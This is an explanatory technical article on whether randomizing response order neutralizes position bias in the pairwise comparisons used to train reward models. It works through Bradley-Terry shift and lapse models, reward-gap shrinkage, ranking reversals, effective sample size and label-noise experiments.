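# Does randomizing the order of responses make position bias harmless for reward learning?

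## Position bias, randomized order and reward models

A reward model is a program, usually a neural network, that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number for how good the response is. Developers of AI language models use these numbers to steer a model toward the answers people prefer. They usually fit the reward model to thousands of comparisons rather than writing the scoring rule by hand. In each comparison, a judge, who may be a paid annotator or another language model, picks the better of two responses to the same prompt.

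Some judges pick the response on the left, or the one they read first, more often than its quality warrants. This tendency is called position bias. The usual remedy is to randomize the order of the responses, on the view that this turns the bias into noise and that more data averages the noise out.

### From a choice to a reward

Developers favor comparisons because judging an answer is much easier than writing a good one. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the training method of the same name (RLHF), Nathan Lambert gives this as a core reason why comparison data works so well, and says it is true of both people and AI models.

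In *Lecture 2* of the accompanying course, Lambert illustrates the data with a prompt that asks for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. Response A names Rayleigh scattering and explains that the atmosphere scatters blue light more. Response B mentions light, the atmosphere "and stuff". The annotator picks A, and the dataset gains one record containing the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response. In some interfaces, annotators also rate how strong their preference is, on a scale of up to eight points, but developers commonly reduce the rating to a plain choice before training. "Chosen" means only that the response beat the alternative next to it, and both may be wrong. A record of this form doesn't include which response was on the left.

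To turn choices into numbers, developers need an assumption about how quality produces choices. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every response a score $r$ and sets the chance that A beats B to

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The difference $r_A - r_B$ is the reward gap. A gap of 0 means a 50% chance, a gap of 1 about 73%, a gap of 3 about 95%. Put the other way round, the gap is the logarithm of the odds that A wins. Only gaps matter, since adding 10 to every score changes no prediction. Lambert calls the model "a useful approximation, not a law of nature", and *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) makes a sharper point, that most preference and reward models rest on the assumption that human labels follow such a formula, often without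 anyone noticing that it is an assumption.

Training then lowers a loss, which for one record is $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$. If the network scores the chosen response 1 higher than the rejected one, the loss is 0.31. If it scores the chosen response 1 lower, the loss is 1.31. Lowering the loss raises the chosen response's score relative to the rejected one's. For a single pair with many votes, the loss is lowest when the predicted win rate equals the observed one, so a response that wins 73 of 100 votes ends up scoring about 1 higher than the other.

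Real datasets almost never have 100 votes on a pair. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) point out in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* that each response typically appears in only one comparison. The network therefore has to generalize from one pair to another through features the texts share, and any averaging of noise happens mostly across different pairs.

Developers use the trained reward model in a few ways. In best-of-N sampling, the language model writes N answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. In rejection sampling, the developer also trains the language model on the selected answers. In reinforcement learning, the developer updates the language model to raise its average reward, minus a penalty for drifting away from the original model.

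### Position bias and randomized order

Position bias is a judge's tendency to choose a response because of where or when it appears, regardless of its content. Suppose two explanations of why the sky is blue both name Rayleigh scattering and differ only in wording. An unbiased judge would pick each half the time. A biased judge might pick whichever comes first 60% of the time, the rate *Writing-Zero* (2025) reports for the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet when it judges paired responses. The direction of the bias varies between judges. In *Cheems* (2025), a project on reward models for Chinese, GPT-4o tended to prefer the later response, while human annotators had no significant preference for either position.

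If the developer always shows A first to the 60% judge, A wins 60% of the votes, and the fitted reward puts it $\log(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$ ahead of an equally good response. If the developer instead randomizes the order, choosing by chance which response comes first (or on the left) in each comparison, A wins 60% of the time when it comes first and 40% when it comes second. A then wins 50% overall, and the fitted gap is zero.

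Response order can be randomized anew for each judgment, or drawn once per pair and shown to everyone who judges that pair. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026), in which AI judges ranked five responses at a time, used a fresh random order for every call to a judge, even though the measured bias was modest. Depending on its position, a response ranked first between 17.9% and 22.4% of the time, against an even share of 20%. *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026) asked 100 annotators to compare AI answers with real forum posts and randomized the order "at the item level", which could mean one order per pair, but the wording doesn't settle it.

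The two designs look alike across a large dataset, because each puts any given kind of response first about half the time, but they differ within a pair. If five annotators share a bias and each gets a fresh order, their errors tend to offset one another. If all five see the same order, they lean the same way and can agree for a reason unrelated to the text. A developer can also avoid relying on chance by having the same judge compare the pair in both orders. This swap test shows whether the verdict follows the content or the position.

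### What a reward model can learn about position

The reward model described so far is a scalar reward model, which scores one response at a time. Its input contains the prompt and a single response, but not whether a judge saw that response first or second, so it cannot represent the rule "prefer the first response". Sun and colleagues note the same property in comparisons, where the prediction depends on the difference between two separate scores, so swapping the responses always swaps the prediction.

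Position affects a scalar reward model only through the labels. If a judge always picks the first response and the developer randomizes the order, each label is random with respect to the text. The scalar model then minimizes its loss by giving both responses in every pair the same score, for a loss of $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ per comparison, and it learns nothing. The outcome is worse without randomization. If the developer always shows a new model's answers first, the scalar model will learn to reward whatever distinguishes the new model's writing.

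A pairwise reward model reads two responses together and judges which is better, while a scalar model scores each response separately. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) trained both kinds on the same human comparisons in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. Their pairwise model receives a prompt followed by "Response 1" and "Response 2", writes a comparison, and ends by naming the better one. Such a model can learn to favor Response 1 because of its position, even if the order was randomized at labeling time. If judges pick the first response 60% of the time, that pattern stays in the data as long as the developer trains the model on the pairs in the order the judges saw. A scalar model can't use the pattern because it doesn't see the order. Wang and colleagues dealt with this by adding a copy of each comparison with the responses swapped and the label changed to match, so that the first response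 wins exactly half the time. Even so, pairwise reward models can still end up with verdicts that depend on order, as the one in *Writing-Zero* did when it at first favored the later response.

### Why randomized bias might be harmless

For a scalar reward model the argument is a good deal stronger than "errors cancel", and it needs very little. Let $f(x)$ be the chance that a judge picks the first response when that response is better than the other by $x$ (with $x$ negative if it is worse). Assume only that $f$ rises with $x$: however biased the judge, a better response in a given slot gets picked more often than a worse one in the same slot. Now let A be better than B by some amount $g$. When A comes first, it wins with probability $f(g)$. When B comes first, A wins with probability $1 - f(-g)$. With a fair coin, A wins overall with probability

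$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,[f(g) - f(-g)]$$

which is above one half for every rising $f$.

Randomizing the order can preserve the correct ranking even when position bias is very large. For example, a judge might pick the first response 90% of the time when it is better and 80% of the time when it is worse. If A is better than B but always comes second, A wins only 20% of the votes, and the fitted reward ranks it below B. With randomized order, A wins 90% of the time in the first slot and 20% in the second, or 55% overall, so the fitted reward ranks it above B.

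The rest of the argument concerns learning across pairs. Because the order is random, no feature of the text is associated with either position. Long answers, polite answers and answers from newer models all get the favored position half the time, so the errors leave no pattern in the text that would make a scalar model prefer the wrong response. Some labels are still wrong, but their effect averages out with more comparisons. Sun and colleagues argue that it also doesn't matter that A's lead is smaller than it should be, because a reward model only needs to rank responses correctly, and any transformation that preserves the ranking leads to the same best answer.

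If all of this holds, the only effect of position bias is that a developer needs some extra labels. But the proof assumes one judge, one curve $f$ that depends only on quality, a scalar model, and a use of the rewards that depends only on their rank.

### Four tests

Whether randomization makes position bias harmless in a given case depends on whether the learned rewards have the right order and scale, whether each annotator's preference keeps its weight, and how many extra comparisons the developer needs.

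It matters most that the learned reward ranks responses correctly. If it scores a worse response above a better one, best-of-N sampling will return the worse response and reinforcement learning will train toward it. The proof above rules out such errors for a single judge whose position bias is the same for every pair. It doesn't rule them out when the bias depends on the text, for example when a tired reader abandons a long second answer halfway.

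Even when the order is randomized, position bias can shrink the gaps between rewards. *OSCAR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI judges, shows that balancing the order removes the net pull toward one slot between equally good responses but leaves the averaged choices less responsive to real differences in quality. Similarly, *Who Judges Matters* (2026) finds that counterbalancing the order for panels of AI judges removes position-following but weakens the measured preference. This doesn't affect uses that depend only on how responses rank, such as best-of-500 sampling, which Sun and colleagues used to test their reward models. The size of the gaps does matter in reinforcement learning with a drift penalty of strength $\beta$, where the ideal trained model multiplies the odds of A over B by $e^{(r_A - r_B)/\beta}$. At $\beta = 1$, a gap of 2 multiplies the odds by about 7.4, but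 if that gap shrinks to 1, it multiplies them by only about 2.7. If every gap shrinks by the same factor, the developer can correct for this by lowering $\beta$ by that factor, but no single $\beta$ can correct every gap if some shrink more than others.

The proof assumed one judge, but real datasets pool many judges, who can disagree about what is good. Suppose 55 of 100 annotators firmly prefer a detailed answer and 45 firmly prefer a terse one. The 45 always read carefully, but the 55 decide 40% of their judgments by position alone. With randomized order, the 55 choose the detailed answer 80% of the time. It therefore gets only 44% of all votes, and the reward model learns that people prefer terse answers. More data won't correct this, because 44% is the true average of the votes. Position bias has reduced the weight of some people's preferences, and randomization spreads that loss evenly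 across positions without restoring the weight. Filtering can reduce it further. *SIPO* (2025), a method for training image generators, randomized the side on which each image appeared and also discarded responses from annotators who picked the same side almost every time. This is sensible quality control, but it also removes any real preferences those annotators expressed.

Position bias also increases the number of comparisons needed. When position decides a label, the label carries no information about content, so a biased dataset's effective sample size, the number of bias-free comparisons that would give the same precision, is smaller than its actual size. The number of votes needed rises quickly as win rates approach one half. Telling a response that wins 55% of votes from a coin flip takes about four times as many votes as telling one that wins 60%. Near ties, pairs whose reward gap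 is so small that position can decide them, therefore need the most comparisons. They are also common. Sun and colleagues found about the same average reward difference in randomly drawn pairs of responses as in pairs they had picked for similar quality.

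## One bias shared by every annotator: a worked example

The proof that a fair coin preserves the better response's lead covers a single pair that judges compare directly. A reward model has to fit many pairs at once with one set of scores. This example shows what position bias does in that setting, under the conditions that favor randomization most. Every annotator has the same tastes and the same bias, a new coin flip decides the order for each judgment, and the number of judgments is unlimited, so there is no sampling noise. More data therefore can't fix any errors that remain.

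### Two models of the same judge

Statisticians met position bias long before reward models existed. Tasters tend to favor the sample they try first, and sports teams win more often at home. In 1977 Roger Davidson and Robert Beaver extended the Bradley-Terry model to allow for this. As Butler and Whelan (2000) write it in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, the chance that item $i$ beats item $j$ when $i$ comes first is

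$$p_{ij} = \frac{\gamma \pi_i}{\gamma \pi_i + \pi_j}$$

where $\pi_i$ and $\pi_j$ are the strengths of the items and $\gamma$ is the advantage of coming first, the same for all items. With $r = \ln \pi$ and $b = \ln \gamma$, this becomes $\sigma(r_i - r_j + b)$ when $i$ comes first and $\sigma(r_i - r_j - b)$ when it comes second. Position adds a constant $b$ to the log-odds of the favored slot, hence the name shift model. At $b = 1$ a judge picks the first of two equally good responses 73% of the time, and at $b = 2$ the figure is 88%. A negative $b$ favors the second slot. Multiplying the strength is a choice, since the order effect could also be a fixed addition to it. Mattos and Ramos (2021), who built the software package described in *Bayesian Paired Comparison with the bpcs package*, count it as an advantage of the multiplicative form that the size of the order effect then doesn't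 depend on the strengths of the items.

A constant shift in log-odds changes the share of votes by an amount that depends on the gap in quality between the two responses. At $b = 2$, moving a response from second place to first raises its share of the votes from 12% to 88% against an equally good response, but only from 88% to 99.8% against one that is 4 points worse.

In the lapse model, by contrast, the judge decides a share $\lambda$ of comparisons by position alone and judges the rest without bias. For example, an annotator might click the left response without reading in one comparison out of five. If the lapses all go to the first slot, a response that is better by $D$ wins with probability $(1-\lambda)\sigma(D) + \lambda$ when it comes first and $(1-\lambda)\sigma(D)$ when it comes second. Its chance of winning is therefore $\lambda$ higher in the first slot than in the second, however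 lopsided the comparison. Liu and colleagues point to a related model, factorBT, which Bugakova and colleagues proposed in 2019. It mixes choices based on quality with choices based on some other feature.

A judge who picks the first of two equal responses 60% of the time could have either a shift of $b = \ln 1.5 \approx 0.41$ or a lapse rate of 0.2. Telling these apart requires easy comparisons. If the first response is worse by 4, the shift judge picks it about 3% of the time and the lapse judge 21%.

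### The averaged choice

Suppose A is better than B by a gap $D$, the judge follows the shift model, and nobody records the order. Half the judgments show A first and half show it second, so A's overall win rate is

$$P = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\sigma(D+b) + \sigma(D-b)\right]$$

Let $x = e^D$ and $c = \cosh b = (e^b + e^{-b})/2$. The number $c$ is 1 for an unbiased judge and grows with bias toward either slot. The two terms in the bracket are $xe^b/(1+xe^b)$ and $xe^{-b}/(1+xe^{-b})$, and putting them over a common denominator gives

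$$P = \frac{x(x+c)}{1+2cx+x^2}, \qquad 1-P = \frac{1+cx}{1+2cx+x^2}$$

The denominators cancel in the odds. The log-odds, which are the gap that a reward model learns from this pair, come to

$$L(D) = D + \ln\frac{x+c}{1+cx}$$

As in the general proof, the better response still wins more often than it loses, because $x(x+c)$ exceeds $1+cx$ by $x^2 - 1$, which is positive exactly when $D$ is. But the learned gap $L(D)$ is smaller than $D$ when $x > 1$ and $c > 1$, because the numerator $x + c$ is then smaller than the denominator $1 + cx$, which makes the logarithm negative.

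The size of the shortfall depends on the gap. At a tie, the slope of $L$ is $2/(1+c)$, which is 0.79 for $b = 1$ and 0.42 for $b = 2$. Near a tie, a strongly biased judge decides mostly by position, so a small improvement in the text changes few votes. When the gap is much larger than $b$, quality decides the vote in either order and the slope approaches 1, leaving a fixed shortfall of $\ln c$, about 0.43 for $b = 1$ and 1.33 for $b = 2$.

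The lapse model bends the curve the other way. Because the coin gives A the favored slot half the time, the lapses split evenly between the two responses:

$$P = (1-\lambda)\,\sigma(D) + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}$$

Flipping an unbiased judge's verdicts at random with probability $\lambda/2$ would produce the same win rate. Near a tie, the learned gap is about $1 - \lambda$ times the true gap. However large the true gap, A's win rate can't exceed $1 - \lambda/2$, so the learned gap can't exceed $\ln((2-\lambda)/\lambda)$. For $\lambda = 0.2$, that limit is $\ln 9$, or about 2.2.

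The table gives the gap that a reward model would learn from unlimited votes on one pair.

| True gap | Shift model, b = 1 | Shift model, b = 2 | Lapse model, λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 1.67 | 1.05 | 1.42 |
| 3 | 2.61 | 1.83 | 1.83 |
| 4 | 3.58 | 2.74 | 2.05 |
| Very large | True gap minus 0.43 | True gap minus 1.33 | 2.20 |

For the judge who picks the first of two equal responses 60% of the time, the damage depends heavily on how the bias is modeled. Modeled as a shift of 0.41, the bias reduces the slope at a tie by 4% and shrinks any gap by at most 0.08. Modeled as a lapse rate of 0.2, it reduces the slope by 20% and imposes the ceiling. Most papers report only the first-slot rate, which isn't enough to predict the damage.

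Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026) reach the same results for the shift model in *DIAL*, a method for combining AI judges with a small number of human votes. Liu and colleagues also prove that the slope stays below its true value at every gap, so the loss isn't confined to near ties. They tested the formula on real AI judges, first estimating each judge's position effect on one set of prompts. On other prompts, they then estimated how strongly the judge's choices followed quality, once with that effect in the model and once without. The slope at a tie predicts the ratio of the two fits. Across the 15 judges with usable ratios, the correlation between predicted and observed ratios, on a log scale, was 0.99, and the observed ratio averaged 1.03 times the predicted one. This is good support for the shift model in AI judges but little evidence about human annotators, who can get bored and stop reading.

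Randomizing the order is still useful. Liu and colleagues work out a case with $b = 1$ in which the better response comes first only 40% of the time. When the two responses are nearly tied, the better one then wins only about 45% of the votes, so the majority favors the worse one. Over gaps from 0 to 1, their fit recovers a slope of 0.53, whereas a fair coin would give about 0.8. They show that balancing the order cancels the part of the error proportional to $b$ but leaves a part proportional to $b^2$. With a fair coin, a small bias therefore does very little harm, but a large one can still do a good deal.

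### Gaps that no longer add up

The gaps shrink by different factors depending on their size, and a scalar reward model can't represent that. If every gap shrank by the same factor, the learned rewards would be the true rewards in different units.

Suppose three responses have true scores of 0, 1 and 2, and the judge has $b = 2$. When votes are averaged over both orders, their log-odds give a gap of 0.45 between neighbors and 1.05 between the top and bottom responses, which is more than the 0.90 the two smaller gaps add up to. A scalar model gives each response one number, so its gap from bottom to top must equal the sum of the two smaller gaps. No set of scores fits all three results, and a larger network doesn't help. Cai and colleagues prove that whenever $b$ isn't zero and the comparisons include a triangle, no scores reproduce the log-odds of the averaged votes exactly, apart from coincidences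 of measure zero.

They add that the misfit may be small, and it is small here. If judges compare the three pairs equally often, the scores that minimize the loss are about 0, 0.50 and 0.99. These scores predict that the middle response beats the bottom one 62.2% of the time, against a true rate of 61.1%, and that the top beats the bottom 73.0% of the time, against 74.1%. They rank the responses correctly and are nearly evenly spaced. For a small $b$, Cai and colleagues find that the learned gap is approximately $D - \frac{b^2}{2}\tanh(D/2)$, which is close to a constant multiple of $D$ when the gaps are small.

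### A reversal through a chain

The misfit does more harm when judges compare only some of the pairs, because the model then has to infer the reward gaps for the other pairs by adding up the gaps it has data on, and those gaps aren't additive.

Let X, Y, A and B be four kinds of answer with true scores $X = 0$, $Y = 1.1$, $A = 2.0$ and $B = 2.2$. Every judge has position bias $b = 2$, a fair coin sets the order of the responses, and the number of votes is unlimited. Judges compare only X with A, X with Y, and Y with B.

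- A is 2.0 better than X and wins 74.1% of their comparisons, so the model scores A at 1.05.
- Y is 1.1 better than X and wins 62.3%, so the model scores Y at 0.50.
- B is 1.1 better than Y and also wins 62.3%, so the model scores B another 0.50 higher, at 1.00.

The learned reward ranks A above B, though B is better, so best-of-N sampling would return A. The judge preferred the better response more than half the time in each of the three pairs, and the model reproduces all three win rates exactly, so checking it against fresh votes on the same pairs would show no error.

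B lost because the judges compared A with X in one large step and B with X in two small ones. Under the shift model, small gaps shrink by a larger proportion than large ones, so a response at the end of a chain of close comparisons is scored too low. Under the lapse model, large gaps shrink by the larger proportion instead. Suppose $\lambda = 0.2$, A is 2.0 better than X by direct comparison, and B is 1.9 better in two steps of 0.95. The reward model learns 1.42 for A and 1.48 for B, so it wrongly ranks B, the response at the end of the chain, above A.

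The reversal needs a strong bias or a very close race. With A at 2.0 and B reached in two equal steps, a judge with $b = 2$ can reverse the ranking when B's true lead is as large as about 0.29. With $b = 1$ the limit is about 0.08, and with the 60% judge's $b = 0.41$ it is about 0.01, which hardly matters. A small number of direct comparisons also corrects the ranking. If judges compare A with B as well, B wins 52.1% of the time, and the model ranks the two correctly once that pair has about a sixth as many votes as each of the others.

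The reversal can't happen in a full tournament, where every response meets every other equally often. Butler and Whelan note that the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores make each item's expected number of wins equal its observed number. Under a fair coin, a better response has a higher win rate than a worse one against every common opponent and beats the worse one more than half the time, so it wins more often in total and gets the higher score.

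Most responses in preference data for reward models appear in a single comparison, so the chain in the example has to run through kinds of answer, not individual texts. A developer who compares each new version of a model only with the previous one would build such a chain of small steps. Chess tournaments also have sparse comparisons. *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects* (Glickman, 2025) analyzes US Chess Opens, where each player met about eight opponents out of several hundred and the pairing rules match players with similar results in the later rounds. A large preference dataset probably links most kinds of answer by many routes, which would dilute the effect, so the four-answer chain is better read as a proof that the guarantee fails than as an estimate of how often.

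### Recording the order

If the shift model holds, the developer can remove all of this distortion by recording which response came first. For a pair with a true gap of 1 and a judge with $b = 2$, the better response wins 95.3% of the votes when it comes first and 26.9% when it comes second. Averaging the percentages gives 61.1%, which corresponds to the learned gap of 0.45 in the table. This average distorts the gap because the bias acts on log-odds. The log-odds of the two percentages are 3 and −1. Their average is 1, the true gap, and half their difference is 2, the bias.

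A reward model doesn't need many votes per pair to use this. The developer replaces the loss $-\log\sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$ with

$$-\log\sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}} \pm b)$$

using the plus sign if the chosen response came first and the minus sign if it came second. Training fits the single extra number $b$ together with the network, and the developer drops it when scoring new responses. The obstacle is that the usual preference record leaves the order out, which is why Liu and colleagues keep each comparison as the judge saw it. For ordinary paired comparisons the tools already exist. Mattos and Ramos's package fits the order term as a named option, though in its convention a positive value favors the second item.

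The fit must also be able to separate $b$ from quality, and Cai and colleagues give an exact condition for this when comparisons connect all the items. Go around any closed loop of comparisons, counting +1 each time the item you are leaving came first and −1 each time it came second. The data determine $b$ exactly when some loop has a nonzero total. The shortest such loop is a pair that judges saw in both orders. Any triangle also works, even if each pair has only one order, because three ones with any signs can't sum to zero. But if judges only compare new models with old ones and always see the new model's answer first, every loop sums to zero, and no amount of data can separate the new models' quality from position bias. Yan (2025), in *Inference in a generalized Bradley-Terry model for paired comparisons with covariates*, states the same limit in another form: the fit can't identify the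 effect of a covariate that is always the difference between fixed attributes of the two items. If the order is randomized separately for every judgment and each pair gets many judgments, both orders will almost certainly appear, which satisfies the condition.

Yan also simulated what happens when the analyst leaves out the order term, and found that the error in the scores didn't shrink as the number of items grew. The lower-numbered item always had the advantage in that simulation, so the result is evidence against fixed orders, not against randomizing the order. Liu and colleagues fitted scores to AI judges' judgments on MT-Bench, a set of 80 test prompts for chat models. Claude-v1 ranked ahead of GPT-4 when the fit ignored position, but GPT-4 came first when the fit included a position term, in agreement with 1,689 human votes. This shows that the order term can change which model ranks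 first, but not that the curve's nonlinearity was responsible, because an uneven split between the two orders could produce the same change.

Fitting $b$ helps much less if the judge lapses. If $\lambda = 0.2$, all lapses go to the first slot, and the true gap is 2, the better response wins 90.5% of the votes in the first slot and 70.5% in the second. Averaging the log-odds gives a gap of 1.56, somewhat better than the 1.42 from the unrecorded data but well short of 2. Recording the order still lets a developer detect the lapses, because the difference between the two win rates is 20 points for every pair, whereas under the shift model it shrinks as the gap grows. A developer who runs the swap test on some easy pairs as well as close ones can see which pattern the judges follow and fit the matching model.

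Both models also assume that the bias is the same for every pair, an assumption recent work has begun to relax. Glickman lets the order effect grow with the average strength of the two competitors. He fitted the model to 24,888 games from 14 US Chess Opens, where the player with the white pieces moves first. In the notation used here, $b$ is about 0.18 for two average players and about 0.22 for two players who are each 2 points stronger. The evidence for this increase is weak, since the 95% interval for its coefficient runs from 0.000 to 0.074. The full model had the best score on Glickman's criterion of fit, but a model with no advantage for white scored better than one with a constant advantage, which is hard to reconcile with an average advantage that is plainly above zero.

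An order effect of this kind doesn't change which competitor comes out ahead in a direct comparison, since the two have the same average strength whichever goes first. But it makes the shrinkage depend on quality. The difference is trivial in chess, where the slope at a tie falls by 0.8% for average players and 1.2% for strong ones. If annotators went from $b = 1$ on poor answers to $b = 2$ on good ones, the model would learn a true gap of 1 as 0.80 among the poor answers and 0.45 among the good ones. A single fitted $b$ wouldn't correct both. Annotators might well behave like this, because two good answers are often harder to tell apart, but Glickman's data can't show whether they do. A bias that depends on the text of one response, such as its length, is a separate and worse problem.

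### What a changed scale does in training

Only the reversals affect best-of-N sampling, but reinforcement learning with a drift penalty of strength $\beta$ also depends on the size of the reward gaps, because it multiplies the odds of A over B by $e^{(r_A - r_B)/\beta}$. At $\beta = 1$, a judge with $b = 2$ cuts the multiplier for a true gap of 1 from 2.7 to 1.6. The trained model stays closer to the starting model than the annotators' preferences justify, as if the developer had set the penalty too high.

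Developers usually tune $\beta$ by looking at the results, so they may correct for the shrinkage without knowing about it. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.42 offsets the loss of slope at a tie, and a gap of 1 then multiplies the odds by 2.9, close to the right value. But large gaps had shrunk by less, so the correction overstates them. A true gap of 4 should multiply the odds by 55 but now multiplies them by about 680. With a lapse rate of 0.2, the matching correction is $\beta = 0.8$, which understates large gaps. The same gap of 4 then multiplies the odds by only about 13.

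So the same tuning pushes too hard toward clearly better answers if the annotators have a constant bias toward one slot, and not hard enough if they sometimes click without reading. If nearly all the gaps that matter in training are below 1, both curves are almost straight over that range and one value of $\beta$ works well. Problems arise when the language model being trained can produce both near ties and answers that differ by 3 or 4 points, as on a prompt where some of its answers are correct and others are badly wrong.

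## Deliberately corrupted labels: how many comparisons the noise costs

The worked example assumed unlimited votes, so it showed only the errors that no amount of data can remove. Developers pay for each label, so they also need to know how many extra comparisons they need because of position bias.

### What one comparison is worth

A vote helps to measure a reward gap only if the chance of winning changes when the gap changes. Votes also scatter by chance, so two equal responses rarely split a hundred votes exactly 50 to 50. Fisher information combines the two facts. It is the square of the rate at which the win probability $P$ changes with the gap $D$, divided by the variance of a single vote:

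$$I = \frac{(dP/dD)^2}{P(1-P)}$$

With $n$ votes on a pair and information $I$ per vote, the standard error of the estimated gap is about $1/\sqrt{nI}$. When an unbiased judge compares two equal responses, $P$ is 1/2 and changes by 1/4 per unit of gap, so $I = 1/4$ and 400 votes give a standard error of 0.1. The effective sample size of a biased dataset is its actual size times the ratio of the biased judge's information per vote to the unbiased judge's.

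In the shift model, let $s = \sigma(b)$ be the rate at which the judge picks the first of two equal responses. If the developer records the order and fits $b$, the win probability at a tie changes with the gap at the rate $s(1-s)$ in either order, and each vote has variance $s(1-s)$. The information per vote is therefore $s(1-s)$, which is $q = 4s(1-s)$ times the 1/4 from an unbiased judge, so the usable share of the comparisons is $q$. Estimating $b$ loses no further information here, because $b$ shifts a response's log-odds of winning in opposite directions in the two orders, while the gap shifts them in the same direction.

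If the developer doesn't record the order, the averaged win rate still changes at the rate $s(1-s)$, but a vote on a tie has the variance of a fair coin, 1/4. The information is therefore $q^2/4$, and the usable share is $q^2$. Recording the order helps because the developer then expects the favored slot to win and doesn't treat those predictable wins as random variation.

At $b = 1$, the shares are 79% with the order recorded and 62% without. At $b = 2$, they are 42% and 18%. So 10,000 comparisons of nearly equal responses from the $b = 2$ judge are equivalent to about 4,200 unbiased ones if the developer recorded the order, and about 1,800 if not.

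If all lapses in the lapse model go to the first slot, the win probability at a tie changes at the rate $(1-\lambda)/4$. The variance of a vote is $(1+\lambda)(1-\lambda)/4$ when the developer knows the order and 1/4 otherwise. The usable shares are therefore $(1-\lambda)/(1+\lambda)$ and $(1-\lambda)^2$, respectively.

### Why the tilt doesn't give the price

For a judge who picks the first of two equal responses 73% of the time, the effective number of comparisons under the shift model ($b = 1$) is 79% of the actual number if the order is recorded and 62% if it isn't. Under the lapse model ($\lambda = 0.46$), the shares are 37% and 29%. For a judge who picks the first response 60% of the time, they are 96% and 92% under the shift model, and 67% and 64% under the lapse model.

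The two judges look identical on pairs of equally good responses because the tilt measures only how often the first response wins those pairs. The number of extra comparisons needed depends on how much a small improvement in the text changes the vote. The shift judge reads every pair but is also swayed by position, while the lapse judge ignores the text in almost half of the comparisons. A tilt pooled across annotators can also mislead, because biases toward opposite positions offset each other.

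When one response is clearly better, the judges differ more in how many extra comparisons they require. The table compares each judge with an unbiased judge at the same gap, and assumes that the developer knows $b$ or $\lambda$ well from other pairs.

| True gap | Shift, b = 1, order recorded | Shift, b = 1, not recorded | Lapse, λ = 0.46, order recorded | Lapse, λ = 0.46, not recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
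| 0 | 79% | 62% | 37% | 29% |
| 1 | 90% | 75% | 35% | 24% |
| 2 | 115% | 105% | 31% | 15% |
| 3 | 136% | 130% | 29% | 7% |

Shares can exceed 100% because, under the shift model, placing the better response in the unfavored slot makes the contest closer, and closer contests give more information about the size of the gap. A response that is better by 3 wins 95% of the time with an unbiased judge, which gives little information about whether the gap is 3 or 4. In the unfavored slot, it wins 88% of the time, which gives more. An ordinary reward model can't use this extra information, because it isn't given $b$ and learns the compressed gap instead. Still, a shift bias wastes few labels on clear pairs. When the gap is 3, a single vote in a random order is right 93% of the time, against 95% for an unbiased judge.

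The lapse judge gets worse as the gap between the two responses grows. When the gap is large, an unbiased judge almost never errs, so nearly all of the lapse judge's wrong votes are lapses. These votes obscure the small differences in win rate that distinguish one large gap from another.

### Flipping labels at random

As the worked example showed, lapses in an unrecorded order have the same effect as flipping an unbiased judge's labels at random, with a flip rate of $\lambda/2$. Researchers who flip labels at random are therefore testing the lapse model, even if they aren't studying position bias. By the formula above, a flip rate of $\varepsilon$ should reduce the effective number of comparisons on close pairs to $(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ of the actual number, which is 64% at a flip rate of 10%, 36% at 20%, 16% at 30% and zero at 50%.

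In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) ran this experiment on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of human comparisons. Wu flipped 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the 160,800 training labels and trained two reward models on each version, with 86 million and 2 billion parameters, using several random seeds for each. On 8,552 held-out pairs with their original labels, accuracy fell by 0.9 points at 10% flipped, 2.5 at 20%, 4.5 at 30%, and 17.4 at 50%, where it was at chance.

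These losses fit the effective sample size well. The first three flip rates amount to 0.64, 1.47 and 2.64 halvings of the data, so if each halving loses 1.7 points, the predicted losses are 1.1, 2.5 and 4.5. This is a weak test, because it adjusts one constant to fit only three numbers, but the constant is plausible. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, cite a gain of 1.1% per doubling for a summarization dataset, and measured average gains of 2.4% to 4.7% per doubling on a safety dataset. The noise already present in HH-RLHF doesn't change the calculation, because near a tie random flips multiply whatever signal remains by $1-2\varepsilon$.

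*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), which trains reward models on graded preferences, reports a closer analogue of lapses, replacing 25%, 50% or all of the original labels with arbitrary ones. Accuracy on RewardBench, a standard set of test pairs for reward models, fell from 84.3% without noise to 80.4%, 75.7% and 53.2%. At 25% and 50% noise, the loss is again roughly constant, at 4 to 5 points per halving of the effective sample size, although the formula is only approximate for graded labels.

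Flipped labels shrink the scale of the rewards before they disrupt the order, which is all that accuracy measures. In Wu's experiment, the average gap between the chosen and the rejected response halved at a flip rate of about 16% for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one. The lapse curve predicts a halving at 25% for close pairs, which falls between those two rates. Shen and colleagues saw the same shrinkage across four datasets and four base models, with predicted win probabilities moving toward one half as they flipped more labels.

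The share of accuracy that a model keeps understates the damage from label noise, because random guessing already scores 50%. With 30% of labels flipped, the models kept between 79% and 95% of their peak accuracy, and Shen and colleagues call the datasets extremely noise invariant. But a model that scores 70% on clean labels and keeps 90% of that scores 63%, so it has lost about a third of its lead over random guessing.

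Wu also used the corrupted reward models to choose the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and scored the choices with the clean model, which was trained without flipped labels. The gain over a random choice was 0.335 for the clean model and shrank as the flip rate rose, to about zero at 50%. Every corrupted model still gave its own choices higher scores as the number of candidates grew, so a developer could not tell from those scores alone that a reward model had learned nothing.

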